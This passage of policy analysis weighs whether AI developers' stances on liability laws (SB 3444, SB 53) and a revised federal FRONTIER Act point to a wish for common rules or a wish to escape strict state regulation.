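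A company's position on liability helps distinguish between these explanations. Liability applies to rivals too, so a developer that only wanted equal treatment would not need to limit it. OpenAI's reported support for SB 3444 therefore fits the self-serving explanation better. The bill would have protected the company from claims over the harms that outsiders have most reason to fear, though OpenAI could reply, as Ball argues, that unpredictable verdicts are a poor way to regulate. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is better evidence of wanting common rules, though the law required little change from it because it already published a safety framework.

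The next Congress may provide a clearer test of what developers want from federal regulation. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Developers should support this version if they mainly want to bind their rivals, because every competitor in the country would have to meet the federal minimum, but oppose it if they mainly want to escape strict state laws.
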